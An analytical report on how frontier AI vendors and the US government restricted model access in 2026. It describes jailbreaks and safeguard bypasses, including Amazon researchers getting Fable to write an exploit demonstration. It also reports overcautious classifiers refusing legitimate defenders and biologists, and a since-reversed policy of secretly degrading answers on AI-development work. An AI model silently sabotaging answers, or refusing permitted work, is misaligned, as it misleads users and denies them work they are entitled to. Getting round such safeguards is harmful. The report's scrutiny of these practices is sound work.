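*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) introduced Google's own access programme, Fairwind, in September for governments and trusted partners. The programme is intended for national cyber agencies, large technology platforms and operators of services such as healthcare and energy. KIberblick's *Gemini 4 Carbon* (2026) reports that Fairwind has more than 650 partners. Organisations apply through a form and undergo a background check. Only their internal security teams may use the models, with logging and secure logins, and they may not share access.

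Fairwind therefore accepts open applications but vets applicants more closely than a simple identity check would. It seems less suited to independent researchers, who don't work in an internal security team.

Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October. *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the model beat Claude Opus 5.5 on a leading index. Google first gave the model to selected cyber defenders and planned to widen access through Fairwind. On 10 November, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a general launch. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reported that the launch covered paying developers, businesses and subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan, which starts at $100 a month in the United States.

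Thirteen days is very little time to repair software. Anthropic reported that serious open-source flaws took two weeks on average to patch. At that pace, if a defender had found a flaw with Carbon on the first day, the patch would have appeared just after the wider release. Some large companies can fix their own products faster, so the head start was of some use to them.

In the earlier illustration of a system with 20 flaws, a two-week head start lets the defender find 3.8 of them. Repairing all of those cuts the risk of a breach from 64 to 56 per cent, and repairing half cuts it to 60 per cent. After eight weeks of full repairs, the risk is 36 per cent.

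Two weeks may be long enough to fix some faults in the model or its safeguards. But approved defenders may not find them, because few will try what criminals or casual troublemakers would. The most useful evidence for the delay would be a list of faults that the first users found and Google fixed before 10 November.

A more general argument is that staging adds little when a developer's other precautions are good. Suppose the developer has tested the model thoroughly for dangerous abilities, allowed a margin for anything the tests missed, made jailbreaks difficult and set up monitoring for misuse. A slow release would then reveal few further problems, and even fewer if the model is only slightly more capable than those already available.

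Those conditions did not hold for Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol had never broken into Zero Energy, and Astra succeeded in every completed run, so the jump in ability was large. Astra's safeguards still failed some of the time in the refusal tests. Carbon's high general ranking is weaker evidence of danger, because a model can improve greatly at programming or research without becoming equally dangerous.

The argument still helps to compare the two companies' methods. If a model's safeguards work, the vendor can give approved defenders the full functions and the public a guarded version on the same day. Attackers gain little from the guarded version, so making the public wait adds little protection. If the safeguards can be bypassed, holding back the whole model is safer, but defenders can rarely do much in two weeks. Google's schedule makes most sense if Google needed a short time to correct specific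 faults.

### What the checks cost defenders

The Hugging Face break-in also showed that safeguards can hurt the people they are supposed to protect. According to Forlini, Hugging Face defended itself with a Chinese open-weight model because Anthropic's models had refused to help. Its need was urgent and legitimate, but its requests probably looked much like an attacker's.

Trusted access could solve this problem, but only for organisations that join before they need it. Axios reported in April that OpenAI expected reviews of new users to take time. During a break-in, an approval that arrives several days later may be useless. Vendors could shorten the wait with an emergency route that gives a verified organisation temporary access to analyse an attack on its own systems, while still blocking help with attacks on anyone else.

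In August, Axios reported that many defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would at first cause more friction than it ultimately wanted. The safeguards might interrupt long tasks or work with no obvious connection to security. A person using ChatGPT might be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the API would stop. A company that uses an agent to repair its software overnight could lose hours of work.

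Identity checks are a problem for security researchers who work under pseudonyms because they study criminals or hostile governments. A hardware key does not help someone who cannot safely give a real name. Most professional teams can probably accept disclosing their identities more easily than unpredictable refusals. This trade-off would be easier to judge if OpenAI published how long approvals take, how often it refuses applicants, and how many refusals it reverses.

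### Safety measure and sales channel

OpenAI has a commercial interest in these defenders. Forlini reports that OpenAI regards security sales as a critical source of revenue and a main priority for its new chief revenue officer. On its *Daybreak* page, OpenAI sells the models together with services from partner companies and Codex Security, which finds and repairs flaws. When the ordinary GPT-5.5 blocked a request, one version of its message invited the user to join the trusted access programme. This helps honest researchers, but it can also bring OpenAI new customers.

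In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to help defenders with little money, including water companies, community banks and open-source maintainers. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* notes that this is credit for OpenAI's own products, and that the company wants recipients to use it within six months. This probably costs OpenAI well below $1 billion, since a service usually costs less to supply than its list price. Organisations that build their work around Daybreak may have to pay to keep using it once the credit runs out.

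The offer could still do a lot of good, because small utilities often run old systems with few security staff. OpenAI had already helped some American water systems after attacks. It also promised training and technical assistance, which may matter more than credits to a team that has never used such tools.

A week later, in *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026), OpenAI offered Daybreak Blue at half price to every verified federal, state, local and tribal government body in the United States. These bodies had to request Daybreak Red separately and pay the standard price. Automatic approval makes sense if the main danger is an impostor, because government bodies are comparatively easy to verify, but it does less to guard against a careless employee or a stolen account.

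The pursuit of sales does not fully explain OpenAI's behaviour, since it delayed a major product and at first withheld Astra's strongest security functions from most of the customers it was courting. But after the Hugging Face incident, another one could have lost it a great deal of business, so caution also made commercial sense. For the lower tiers, concern for safety and the pursuit of sales would lead to the same behaviour, so the number of approved organisations and the size of the credits cannot show which motive was at work. Comparing approval rates for large paying customers and unpaid maintainers who do similar work would be more informative.

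## Claude Fable 5: a restricted public version and limits on AI developers

Anthropic released a model to the public with its most dangerous functions blocked almost three months before OpenAI did the same with Astra. It launched the model in two versions on 9 June 2026. Anyone could use Claude Fable 5, while Claude Mythos 5 went to the vetted members of Project Glasswing as the successor to Mythos Preview. The two versions have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that pass requests on some subjects to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

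In April, Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview partly because it could not yet block the model's most dangerous output. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced that the safeguards were now strong enough for a general release. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours trying to break them for a reward without finding a universal jailbreak, a method that makes a model respond as though it had no safeguards. However, AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic aimed to make any remaining jailbreak so slow and costly that it could catch the attempt before anyone used the method widely.

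Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a technical and safety report on the model, gives scores for both versions. On SWE-bench Pro, a test of realistic programming tasks, Fable scored 80 per cent and Mythos 80.3. The difference was larger on Terminal-Bench, where models operate a computer by typing commands. Mythos scored 88 per cent, Fable 84.3 and Opus 4.8 on its own 82.7. The safeguards interrupted about a fifth of Fable's attempts and left Opus to finish them, which removed most of Fable's lead over the older model.

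Anthropic put the average at fewer than 5 per cent of sessions, but this is a poor guide to the rate for security engineers or biologists, whose ordinary work is what the safeguards are designed to detect.

### What happens to a flagged request

Suppose a user asks Fable to write code that exploits a software flaw, or to help design a drug molecule.

1. A classifier checks the request. It also checks everything else the model reads, including attached files and search results, so text that the user never typed can set it off.
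2. In Claude's apps, Opus receives the flagged request instead, and a notice tells the user which model is answering. Through the API, the request fails by default and returns a code for the reason. A developer can arrange for another model to take over.
3. Opus applies its own safeguards and may refuse as well.
4. In the apps, the conversation stays with Opus until the user switches back. The flagged message is still part of the conversation, so it may trigger the classifier again.

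This design is sensible if the aim is to limit marginal risk. An attacker who triggers the classifier gets only the help that Opus already offered everyone, and a student who triggers it by mistake still gets an answer. The design mainly disadvantages customers who pay for the strongest model to do a long task and get weaker work halfway through.

### Biology that Anthropic blocked on purpose

Anthropic blocked far more biology than it considered dangerous. It judged that Mythos 5 could probably speed up expert teams trying to develop new biological weapons. The model was still too weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from serious errors to replace most world-class specialists, but Anthropic was less sure of this than with earlier models.

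Filtering biology questions is difficult because useful and harmful research overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic therefore launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked. It estimated that waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

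Users noticed the safeguards immediately. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, quotes Behnam Neyshabur, who once co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, mocking Fable for turning away people who work on AI for cancer. Even Andrej Karpathy, a well-known researcher who had joined Anthropic the month before, called the safeguards "a little too trigger-happy".

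On 7 August Anthropic introduced a retrained classifier, which reduced biology fallbacks by about 85 per cent in its tests. If the mix of questions was similar before and after, the same share of the original fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic now accepts. Most of these requests concerned everyday matters, such as symptoms, laboratory results and coursework. Two months of bad answers to such questions was a real drawback, though a modest one because Opus could usually answer them adequately.

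Professional biologists gained much less. Fable still hands over questions about virology, toxicology and drug design, and Anthropic advises against using it for professional biology research. These blocks are mostly deliberate, so a better classifier would not remove them. The remedy is a separate access route, and it was slow to arrive:

- In June, Anthropic promised access for a small number of researchers within weeks.
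- In August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* reported that the first participants had enrolled in a programme developed with the US government.
- In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which offers the Mythos version with looser biology safeguards. At that point only a set of American organisations could use the new Mythos model.
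- With the current version, life scientists can apply to the programme, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

A US government order interrupted access to both models three days after their launch, which may explain part of the delay. But biologists outside the United States still could not get access to the full model in early September.

It is hard to say how much the wide block improved safety. Anthropic has published the reduction in fallbacks, but it would be more useful to compare how many dangerous requests each version of the classifier caught and missed in the same test. The block also does not protect against theft of the model. Anthropic conceded that a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of gaining access to the unprotected model's biological abilities, for example by stealing the weights.

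### Thirty days of records

The launch also ended a privacy option for business customers. Anthropic would keep all requests and answers on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, even when customers used the models through another company's cloud. It promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases. Like OpenAI's limits on zero data retention, the policy was meant to help detect misuse spread over many requests.

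Other people may also be interested in stored records. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* warned customers that safety monitoring was now closely linked to possible government access.

Twelve weeks later, Anthropic offered an alternative called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. The customer stores the records in its own cloud, automatic monitoring still runs on them, and by default the customer's own staff carry out any human review. This suits a bank that worries about a rogue employee, but it would be a poor check on a front company set up by spies, because the staff would be reviewing themselves. The arrangement's effectiveness against misuse therefore depends heavily on which customers Anthropic considers eligible.

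The new system was not ready in September, and in the meantime Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable without having their records retained. That weakens the claim that retaining every customer's records had been essential in June. Anthropic may have learned that it could safely trust some customers, or it may have been losing sales.

### The limit that users could not see

The launch announcement described filters for hacking, biology and chemistry, and distillation. A fourth restriction, described only in the 319-page system card, applied to people building advanced AI models. It covered work such as designing AI chips or writing software that spreads a model's training across many computers.

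Fable would answer these requests, but Anthropic would make the answers worse, without notifying the user or falling back to Opus. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* preserves the original passage, which Anthropic has since replaced. The passage lists three possible methods: changing the prompt, altering the model's internal activity while it works, and applying a small amount of fine-tuning. Anthropic estimated that these interventions would affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 per cent of organisations.

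The first figure is small, but the second means that the effect on some organisations could be much larger. If all the affected traffic came from organisations that together sent 0.1 per cent of requests, Fable would be giving weakened answers to 30 per cent of their requests. If they were heavy users who sent 3 per cent of all requests, the share would be 1 per cent. Anthropic's estimate does not distinguish between these cases.

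A hidden limit is harder to evade, because users who see a refusal know to rephrase the request and try again. But an honest customer could not tell a sabotaged answer from an ordinary bad one, and might waste days on it. Customers who don't know that a filter has caught them also can't report the mistake, so false alarms would have gone uncorrected. And a scientist who measured how well Fable does AI research could have unknowingly published results for a deliberately weakened model.

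People who usually disagree with each other criticized the policy fiercely. Goldman reports that Nathan Lambert, who builds open models, called it "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, wrote that such "secret sabotage" greatly strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopoly.

Anthropic backed down the next day. It apologised and told Goldman that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". It would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and notify the user, as it did with biology requests, and it would give API users a reason. Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June. It also warned that users might see more false alarms while it refined the new classifiers.

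Anthropic apologized for the secrecy but kept the restriction. Willison welcomed the change, though he thought it would be much better to drop this category of refusals entirely.

### A safety aim or a restraint on rivals

Anthropic's safety argument is that Claude might help other developers build systems as dangerous as Anthropic's own "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". The company had raised this concern in a risk report in February, four months before the launch, so it probably did not invent the argument to defend the limit. It also admitted it was uncertain how serious the risk was.

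The system card also gives a commercial reason. Anthropic's terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and the company wanted to enforce the ban against those most willing to break it. To enforce a contract, a vendor has to discover a breach and act on it, whereas a classifier stops the work immediately, before any dispute over whether the customer's model competes. In one heading, the system card uses the term "competitive use safeguards" for the restrictions.

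After the backlash, a spokesperson gave a third reason for the limits, saying they would keep Claude from eroding the lead of the United States and its allies in chips and the software that runs them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*). This may justify refusing to optimise a Chinese chip, but it doesn't justify refusing to help an American university build a training system.

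Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast.ai, objected that the company with the best model could keep using it to advance AI while hindering everybody else. He proposed the reverse: the leader would be barred from using its top model to advance AI, but others would be allowed to. He argued that the frontier would then, by definition, stand still, but a rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one. He is right about the imbalance, though. Anthropic's staff used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, and the system card's examples include research on how to steer a model.

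Mowshowitz regards it as legitimate for Anthropic to keep others from building frontier models with Fable, even if the motive is partly competitive, and calls only the hidden version of the restriction a serious mistake. *Behold Mythos!*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, compares the visible rule to Microsoft forbidding developers to write Windows programs that compete with its own. Anthropic in effect replies that such bans are standard among AI companies. That fairly answers the charge that it behaved unusually, but a rule can restrain competition even when the whole industry has it.

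In June, the restriction probably brought little safety benefit and did little competitive harm. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was not close to replacing its researchers and saw no sign that AI had lastingly doubled the company's pace of progress. Denying Fable to a rival therefore cannot have slowed that rival very much, especially as the rival still had Opus.

Blocked developers were still harmed somewhat, because they could not get equal help elsewhere. On the hardest tasks in FrontierCode, a test of professional programming, Fable 5 scored 29.3 per cent, Opus 4.8 scored 13.4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 5.7. The gap has since shrunk. On a later version of the test, Fable 5.2 scores 49.1 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 42.8.

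The rule also burdens Google and OpenAI less than start-ups and universities, which usually don't have strong models of their own to use for AI research. It therefore makes more sense as a way to stop less careful developers from catching up than as a way to slow the leading companies. A company worried about competition would also want to stop others from catching up.

Such a ban is evidence that a company is trying to entrench itself, since it withholds a tool from people because they are competitors. To show that it has actually entrenched Anthropic, someone would have to find developers who abandoned or delayed a model because they could not get comparable help.

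### What would tell the two motives apart

A rule made for safety and a rule made against rivals would treat some customers differently:

| Situation | If the aim is safety | If the aim is to hold back rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own AI research | Comparable limits, or approval from outsiders | No limits |
| A competitor with equally good safeguards | Exempt | Blocked |
| A careless developer that does not compete | Blocked | Allowed |
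| Independent evaluators and safety researchers | Exempt after vetting | Blocked if their work could help a competitor |

Requiring identical limits inside Anthropic would be too strict a test, because the company has to do AI research with its models to study their dangers. It could still separate that research from work on making the next model stronger, and have an outside body approve the work on stronger models. METR, an independent evaluator, tested what Mythos 5 could do, which is different from reviewing how Anthropic uses it.

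Exemptions would be easier to introduce. Anthropic already runs verification programmes for security and the life sciences, and could open a third for AI evaluators and academic researchers. A competitor could qualify by showing that its safeguards match Anthropic's. This exemption follows almost directly from the stated reason for the limit, which was concern about developers who lack such safeguards.

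Outside reviewers could test the classifier directly. They might take 500 requests, some flagged and some not, remove the customers' names, and judge how much each request would help someone build a dangerous system. If Fable had blocked competitors' routine engineering while allowing equally risky work by others, that would strongly support the competitive reading.

For now, Anthropic's wording fits the competitive reading better. Its developer guide, *Refusals and fallback*, defines the category as requests that could help with "the development of competing AI models", which Anthropic's commercial terms restrict. The guide adds that harmless machine-learning work can also trigger the filter. A definition written for safety would mention the size of the planned model or the precautions around it.

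### Distillation and the accusations against Chinese developers

Distillation raises the same question more sharply, because a rival trains its own model on Claude's answers. This usually costs much less than developing the same abilities independently.

Training a model on another model's output is not improper in itself, and the dispute is about permission and scale. The Stanford group that turned LLaMA into a cheap chatbot used examples generated by an OpenAI model, and Anthropic's own training data include text from other models, which may be earlier versions of Claude.

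In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. It attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and about 150,000 to DeepSeek. The US science adviser later accused Moonshot of distilling Fable.

These figures come from Anthropic's own records, and outsiders cannot check how it linked the accounts to the companies. They also measure how much text the developers collected, not how much it improved their models. DeepSeek's share was less than 1 per cent of the total, which could hardly account for most of a large model's ability. However, a small set of well-chosen examples can teach a particular skill.

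Anthropic's safety argument is that a copy can inherit the original's abilities without its safeguards. This is plausible, particularly when the copier publishes the weights. The copied material should contain few of the most dangerous answers, since Fable's other filters divert requests about hacking and biology. But a model that is good at general programming also has much of the ability needed to hack, as the filtered Kimi K3.1 Pro showed.

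The commercial argument is simpler. Anthropic spends heavily on training, and a competitor that learns from Claude's answers can sell a similar product for less. The same measures protect both safety and Anthropic's commercial interests, so the company would have good reason to adopt them even if a copy posed no danger.

Anthropic's treatment of the model's reasoning shows the overlap. Before answering, Claude reasons in text that users can see only in summary, and this text is valuable for training a model to imitate it. Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the text on any subject, whether recipes or viruses. Its developer guide warns that ordinary software can trigger the filter, for example by asking the model to fill in a field called "reasoning". Fable 5.1 also restricted how new API accounts can edit earlier parts of a conversation, which blocked a known extraction technique but broke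 a few customers' software.

### Customers barred by country or owner

Vendors also exclude whole groups of customers. OpenAI offered GPT-3 only in supported countries, and Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies more than half owned, directly or indirectly, by firms based in places where it does not sell Claude, regardless of where those companies operate.

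Anthropic gave both security and competitive reasons. It argued that governments such as China's can compel companies to hand over data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that these companies could use Claude, including through distillation, to advance their own AI and compete with American and allied firms.

The rule's main attraction is that ownership is easier to check than intention. But ownership is a crude measure of danger. The rule excludes a Chinese retailer's Singapore subsidiary that wants help with spreadsheets, while someone trying to distill the model can evade it by using false identities. The accounts that Anthropic reported in February gained access even though Claude was not on sale in China. The rule gives Anthropic clear grounds for closing such accounts, but Anthropic still has to monitor how people use the model to find them.

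Limits on unusual patterns of use would burden fewer innocent customers than a ban by ownership, and would also catch someone distilling the model from a permitted country. They would do less to address the fear that a government might pressure an otherwise honest company. A ban by ownership is therefore easier to defend for Mythos, which someone could use to do serious damage in a single session, than for routine office work with a weaker Claude model.

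### What Fable blocks now

Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* sets out the treatment of flagged requests in Fable 5.2, the current version. All four kinds of restriction survive in some form:

| Subject | At launch in June | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Opus 4.8 answers | Routine security work allowed, with frequent interruptions; Opus 4.8 handles requests for exploits and malware |
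| Biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 answers almost everything | Opus 5 answers much of the dual-use work, including drug design |
| Advanced AI development | Fable gives a weakened answer without notice | Opus 5 answers, with a notice |
| Copying the model | Opus 4.8 answers | No model answers requests for Fable's private reasoning |

The AI development category now includes low-level software for "certain non-standard chips". This addition fits the national security reason better than the original worry about how fast AI is advancing, though Anthropic does not list the chips.

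Anthropic has also begun charging for some requests that Fable blocks before producing any output, namely those about biology, AI development and the model's reasoning. The charge is meant to discourage people from probing the filters, and Anthropic says false alarms are rarest in these categories. Charging is more honest than a hidden limit, but it is poorly targeted. At Fable 5's price of $10 per million input tokens, an attacker would pay $40 for 10,000 probes of 400 tokens each, while a researcher whose request includes 100,000 tokens of code or data would pay $1 for every false alarm.

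## The US government's access orders of 2026

Anthropic initially chose who could use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. On 12 June 2026, three days after their launch, the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from both models, and that evening Anthropic turned them off for everyone. Two weeks later, OpenAI offered its new GPT-5.6 only to customers the Trump administration had approved.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
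|---|---|
| 2 June | President Trump signs an executive order on vetting powerful models before release |
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 12 June | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both; Anthropic shuts out all customers |
| 26 June | Government lets some US organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI starts a restricted preview of GPT-5.6 |
| 30 June | Commerce Department lifts its controls |
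| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |
| 9 July | OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to the public |

### A voluntary system that was not ready

The White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a way of examining powerful models before release. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", and can choose those partners together with officials.

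Participation is voluntary, and the order states that this part of the order does not authorise a licensing requirement. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the system "voluntary in form" but pointed to the substantial machinery behind it, including the classified tests and a government-managed review period.

The order's text puts the 30-day review before selected defenders get the model, although some accounts, including *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI* by Hayes, Jolson and colleagues, describe it as a review before public release. The earlier review does more harm because open-weight developers keep working while only the government has the model, which shortens the defenders' head start. Glasswing's members had Mythos Preview for about four months before GLM-5.3 appeared, and a full review would have cut that to about three.

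Keeping the tests classified makes it harder for developers to train a model to pass them, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether officials treat every company alike.

The framework was not due until 1 August. When officials acted against Fable in June they used export controls, which are compulsory.

### Why a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

Anthropic received the order at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Washington time. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to suspend access for every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees.

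The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A vendor can usually estimate users' locations from their internet addresses, but an address doesn't show whether an engineer in Boston is French or American. Nationality is even harder to check for business customers, because the vendor sees the company's account, not its individual users. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client guide from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that letting a foreign employee use a controlled model can count as an export even inside the United States. The same problem arises when that employee uses an internal tool that passes requests to the model.

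Shutting out everyone was the only safe way for Anthropic to comply that evening, because even a quick check with a small error rate would have admitted some people whom the government had barred. Suppose Fable had 100 million users, half of them foreign. A check that identified foreigners with 99 per cent accuracy would still have admitted 500,000 of them.

Greenberg Traurig describes the order as the first known American use of export controls to restrict a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

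### Was Fable dangerous?

The government acted after it learned that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that showed how to exploit a flaw. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the administration also feared misuse by military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and elsewhere.

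Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and gave users nothing they could not get from other models. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried could write the same exploit demonstration, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reached a similar conclusion. He reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026) quotes him as saying that "pretty much nobody in the cybersecurity industry" saw a factual basis for the order. He can't speak for the whole industry, but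 ABC News reports that a broad group of security experts also criticised the government.

Amazon's findings justified very little when judged by marginal risk. It matters more whether the same weakness could have given an attacker access to Mythos's full abilities. Anthropic says the weakness exposed none of them, and that government testers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. But Britain's AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak before the launch, so officials had good reason to ask. They could have answered much of the question with a few days of joint testing before ordering a recall.

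A ban on foreigners is also an odd remedy for a jailbreak, because an American criminal could use the jailbreak just as well. And Mythos 5 was available only to vetted partners, who already had most of the functions that Fable's safeguards blocked. The ban makes more sense against foreign intelligence services, although they could get around it with stolen accounts or American front companies. Perhaps officials chose it because export controls were the compulsory power available to them.

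Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that some observers saw the order as further punishment for Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, could not tell whether the motive was punishment or extreme caution about national security. Peter Girnus, a security researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product as a munition.

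### What changed before access returned

Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time and sends the blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that some users complained within days of Fable's return that it had become worse. If other models could already do what the classifier blocks, honest programmers got a less useful tool for a very small gain in safety.

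The political conditions may matter more than the filter. Sobhan reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in a letter seen by Reuters, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if Anthropic failed to meet its commitments or if circumstances changed.

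Anthropic also promised to give the government broader early access to new models and their safeguards, along with staff and computing power for testing. Ten days before the shutdown, the executive order had made such cooperation optional, but a company whose best product has just been recalled, and could be recalled again, is much less free to refuse.

Mythos 5 returned more slowly than Fable. The government approved access for some US organisations on 26 June. When the controls ended four days later, the rest of Glasswing's American and foreign members still had to wait while Anthropic coordinated with officials about their access.

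The dispute also showed that nobody had an agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak is. Anthropic began drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Their proposal scores a jailbreak on four points:

- how much it adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily someone else could find or obtain it

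On Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the scale's first two criteria. The scale would have given officials a reason to wait, or Anthropic a reason to act sooner if the finding had been worse. But companies that sell models are writing the scale, and they would benefit if it rated most jailbreaks as minor. Government testers or independent researchers should at least score the same cases separately and compare results.

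### GPT-5.6 Sol and its approved customers

OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June, with Sol as the strongest of three versions. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company was limiting initial access, at the government's request, to a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with officials. The Next Web's *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* reports that the government individually approved about 20 partners. OpenAI had not named any of them at the time of the announcement.

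OpenAI complied but objected to this becoming "the long-term default". It argued that the process kept the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. The company said it had agreed only because this seemed the best route to a wide release within weeks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, told employees much the same in a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

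The restriction was short. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the government cleared the model after further meetings and tests by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. General access followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. Notebookcheck's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 is here* (2026) confirms that the general release covered ChatGPT, the API and OpenAI's coding tool Codex.

Two weeks gave the approved customers little time to repair software, as with Gemini 4 Carbon. The stronger argument for the delay is that it gave CAISI time to test the model. Altman said OpenAI made many changes during its talks with officials (Fortune, 2026). If those changes fixed real weaknesses, the delay was worthwhile. But CAISI could have tested the model before the announcement without the government approving a list of customers. Officials published no criteria for the list, so an excluded company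 could not tell what it had failed to show.

OpenAI rated Sol below its own "Critical" level for hacking. In tests on the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an exploit, but did not produce a complete working attack without help. A list of approved customers also could not have stopped the Hugging Face break-in that July, because OpenAI's own agents, some of them using Sol, carried it out.

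The treatment of OpenAI is evidence that officials were worried about hacking in general, not only about Anthropic. But they asked OpenAI to delay a launch and forced Anthropic to withdraw a product already on sale. Earlier cooperation doesn't fully explain this difference. OpenAI had been discussing its release with the administration since before the Fable order, but Anthropic had also worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards before launch.

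### Turning off a model in an evening

Kahn reported Fable's shutdown about seven hours after Anthropic received the order. Anthropic described Fable as a commercial model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Meta, by contrast, had no way to shut down LLaMA after it leaked.

The ability to shut off a hosted model is a real safety advantage. If someone discovered a simple prompt that gave anyone the full abilities of Mythos, the vendor could stop further use the same day, repair the safeguards and bring the model back. Users would keep any attack code they had already saved, but nobody could get more from the model. The Fable shutdown shows that a vendor can cut off access this way, but not that doing so prevented any harm, since the known jailbreak produced nothing that other models could not.

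For customers, the same switch is a risk they cannot control. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to look for sales platforms, coding tools and automated agents that might call Fable without anyone having chosen it, for example because the software always uses the newest model. Opus 4.8 was still available as a substitute, but a bank or hospital may have to test a replacement before relying on it, and may have promised its own customers to use a particular model.

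Fable had been on sale for only three days, so few companies could have come to depend on it. The same order against a model that a hospital had used for a year would do far more damage. The limited disruption in June is therefore weak evidence that sudden withdrawals are tolerable.

Foreign customers have the most reason to worry, because the order targeted them and American customers lost access only as a side effect. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power a "kill switch" and saw it as a reason for the EU to develop its own AI. Companies can protect themselves from another shutdown by running an open-weight model themselves. Each recall based on weak evidence makes users more likely to switch to such models, which nobody can recall even when there is good evidence for doing so.

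The order barred certain people from using Fable for any purpose, so even a Canadian using it to edit a cookbook would have violated the order. Anthropic therefore could not limit the damage by sending all security-related requests to Opus 4.8 and leaving the rest of Fable running, although it already had the filters to do this.

### A vendor as a supply-chain risk

In the Pentagon dispute, the roles were reversed. Anthropic was the one imposing limits, and the US government was the customer that objected.

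The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, had used versions of Claude built for national security work since March 2025. Anthropic's terms for this work were looser than its public terms and allowed offensive hacking, but they prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026, the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered that its AI contracts permit "any lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible.

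On 27 February Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that excludes a supplier from sensitive systems. His department relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results.

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, D.C., 25 September |
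|---|---|---|
| Law in question | Section 3252, on military procurement | A broader supply-chain security law from 2018 |
| Anthropic's influence over Claude | It cannot access, alter or shut down models already on Pentagon systems | It shapes every new version through training |
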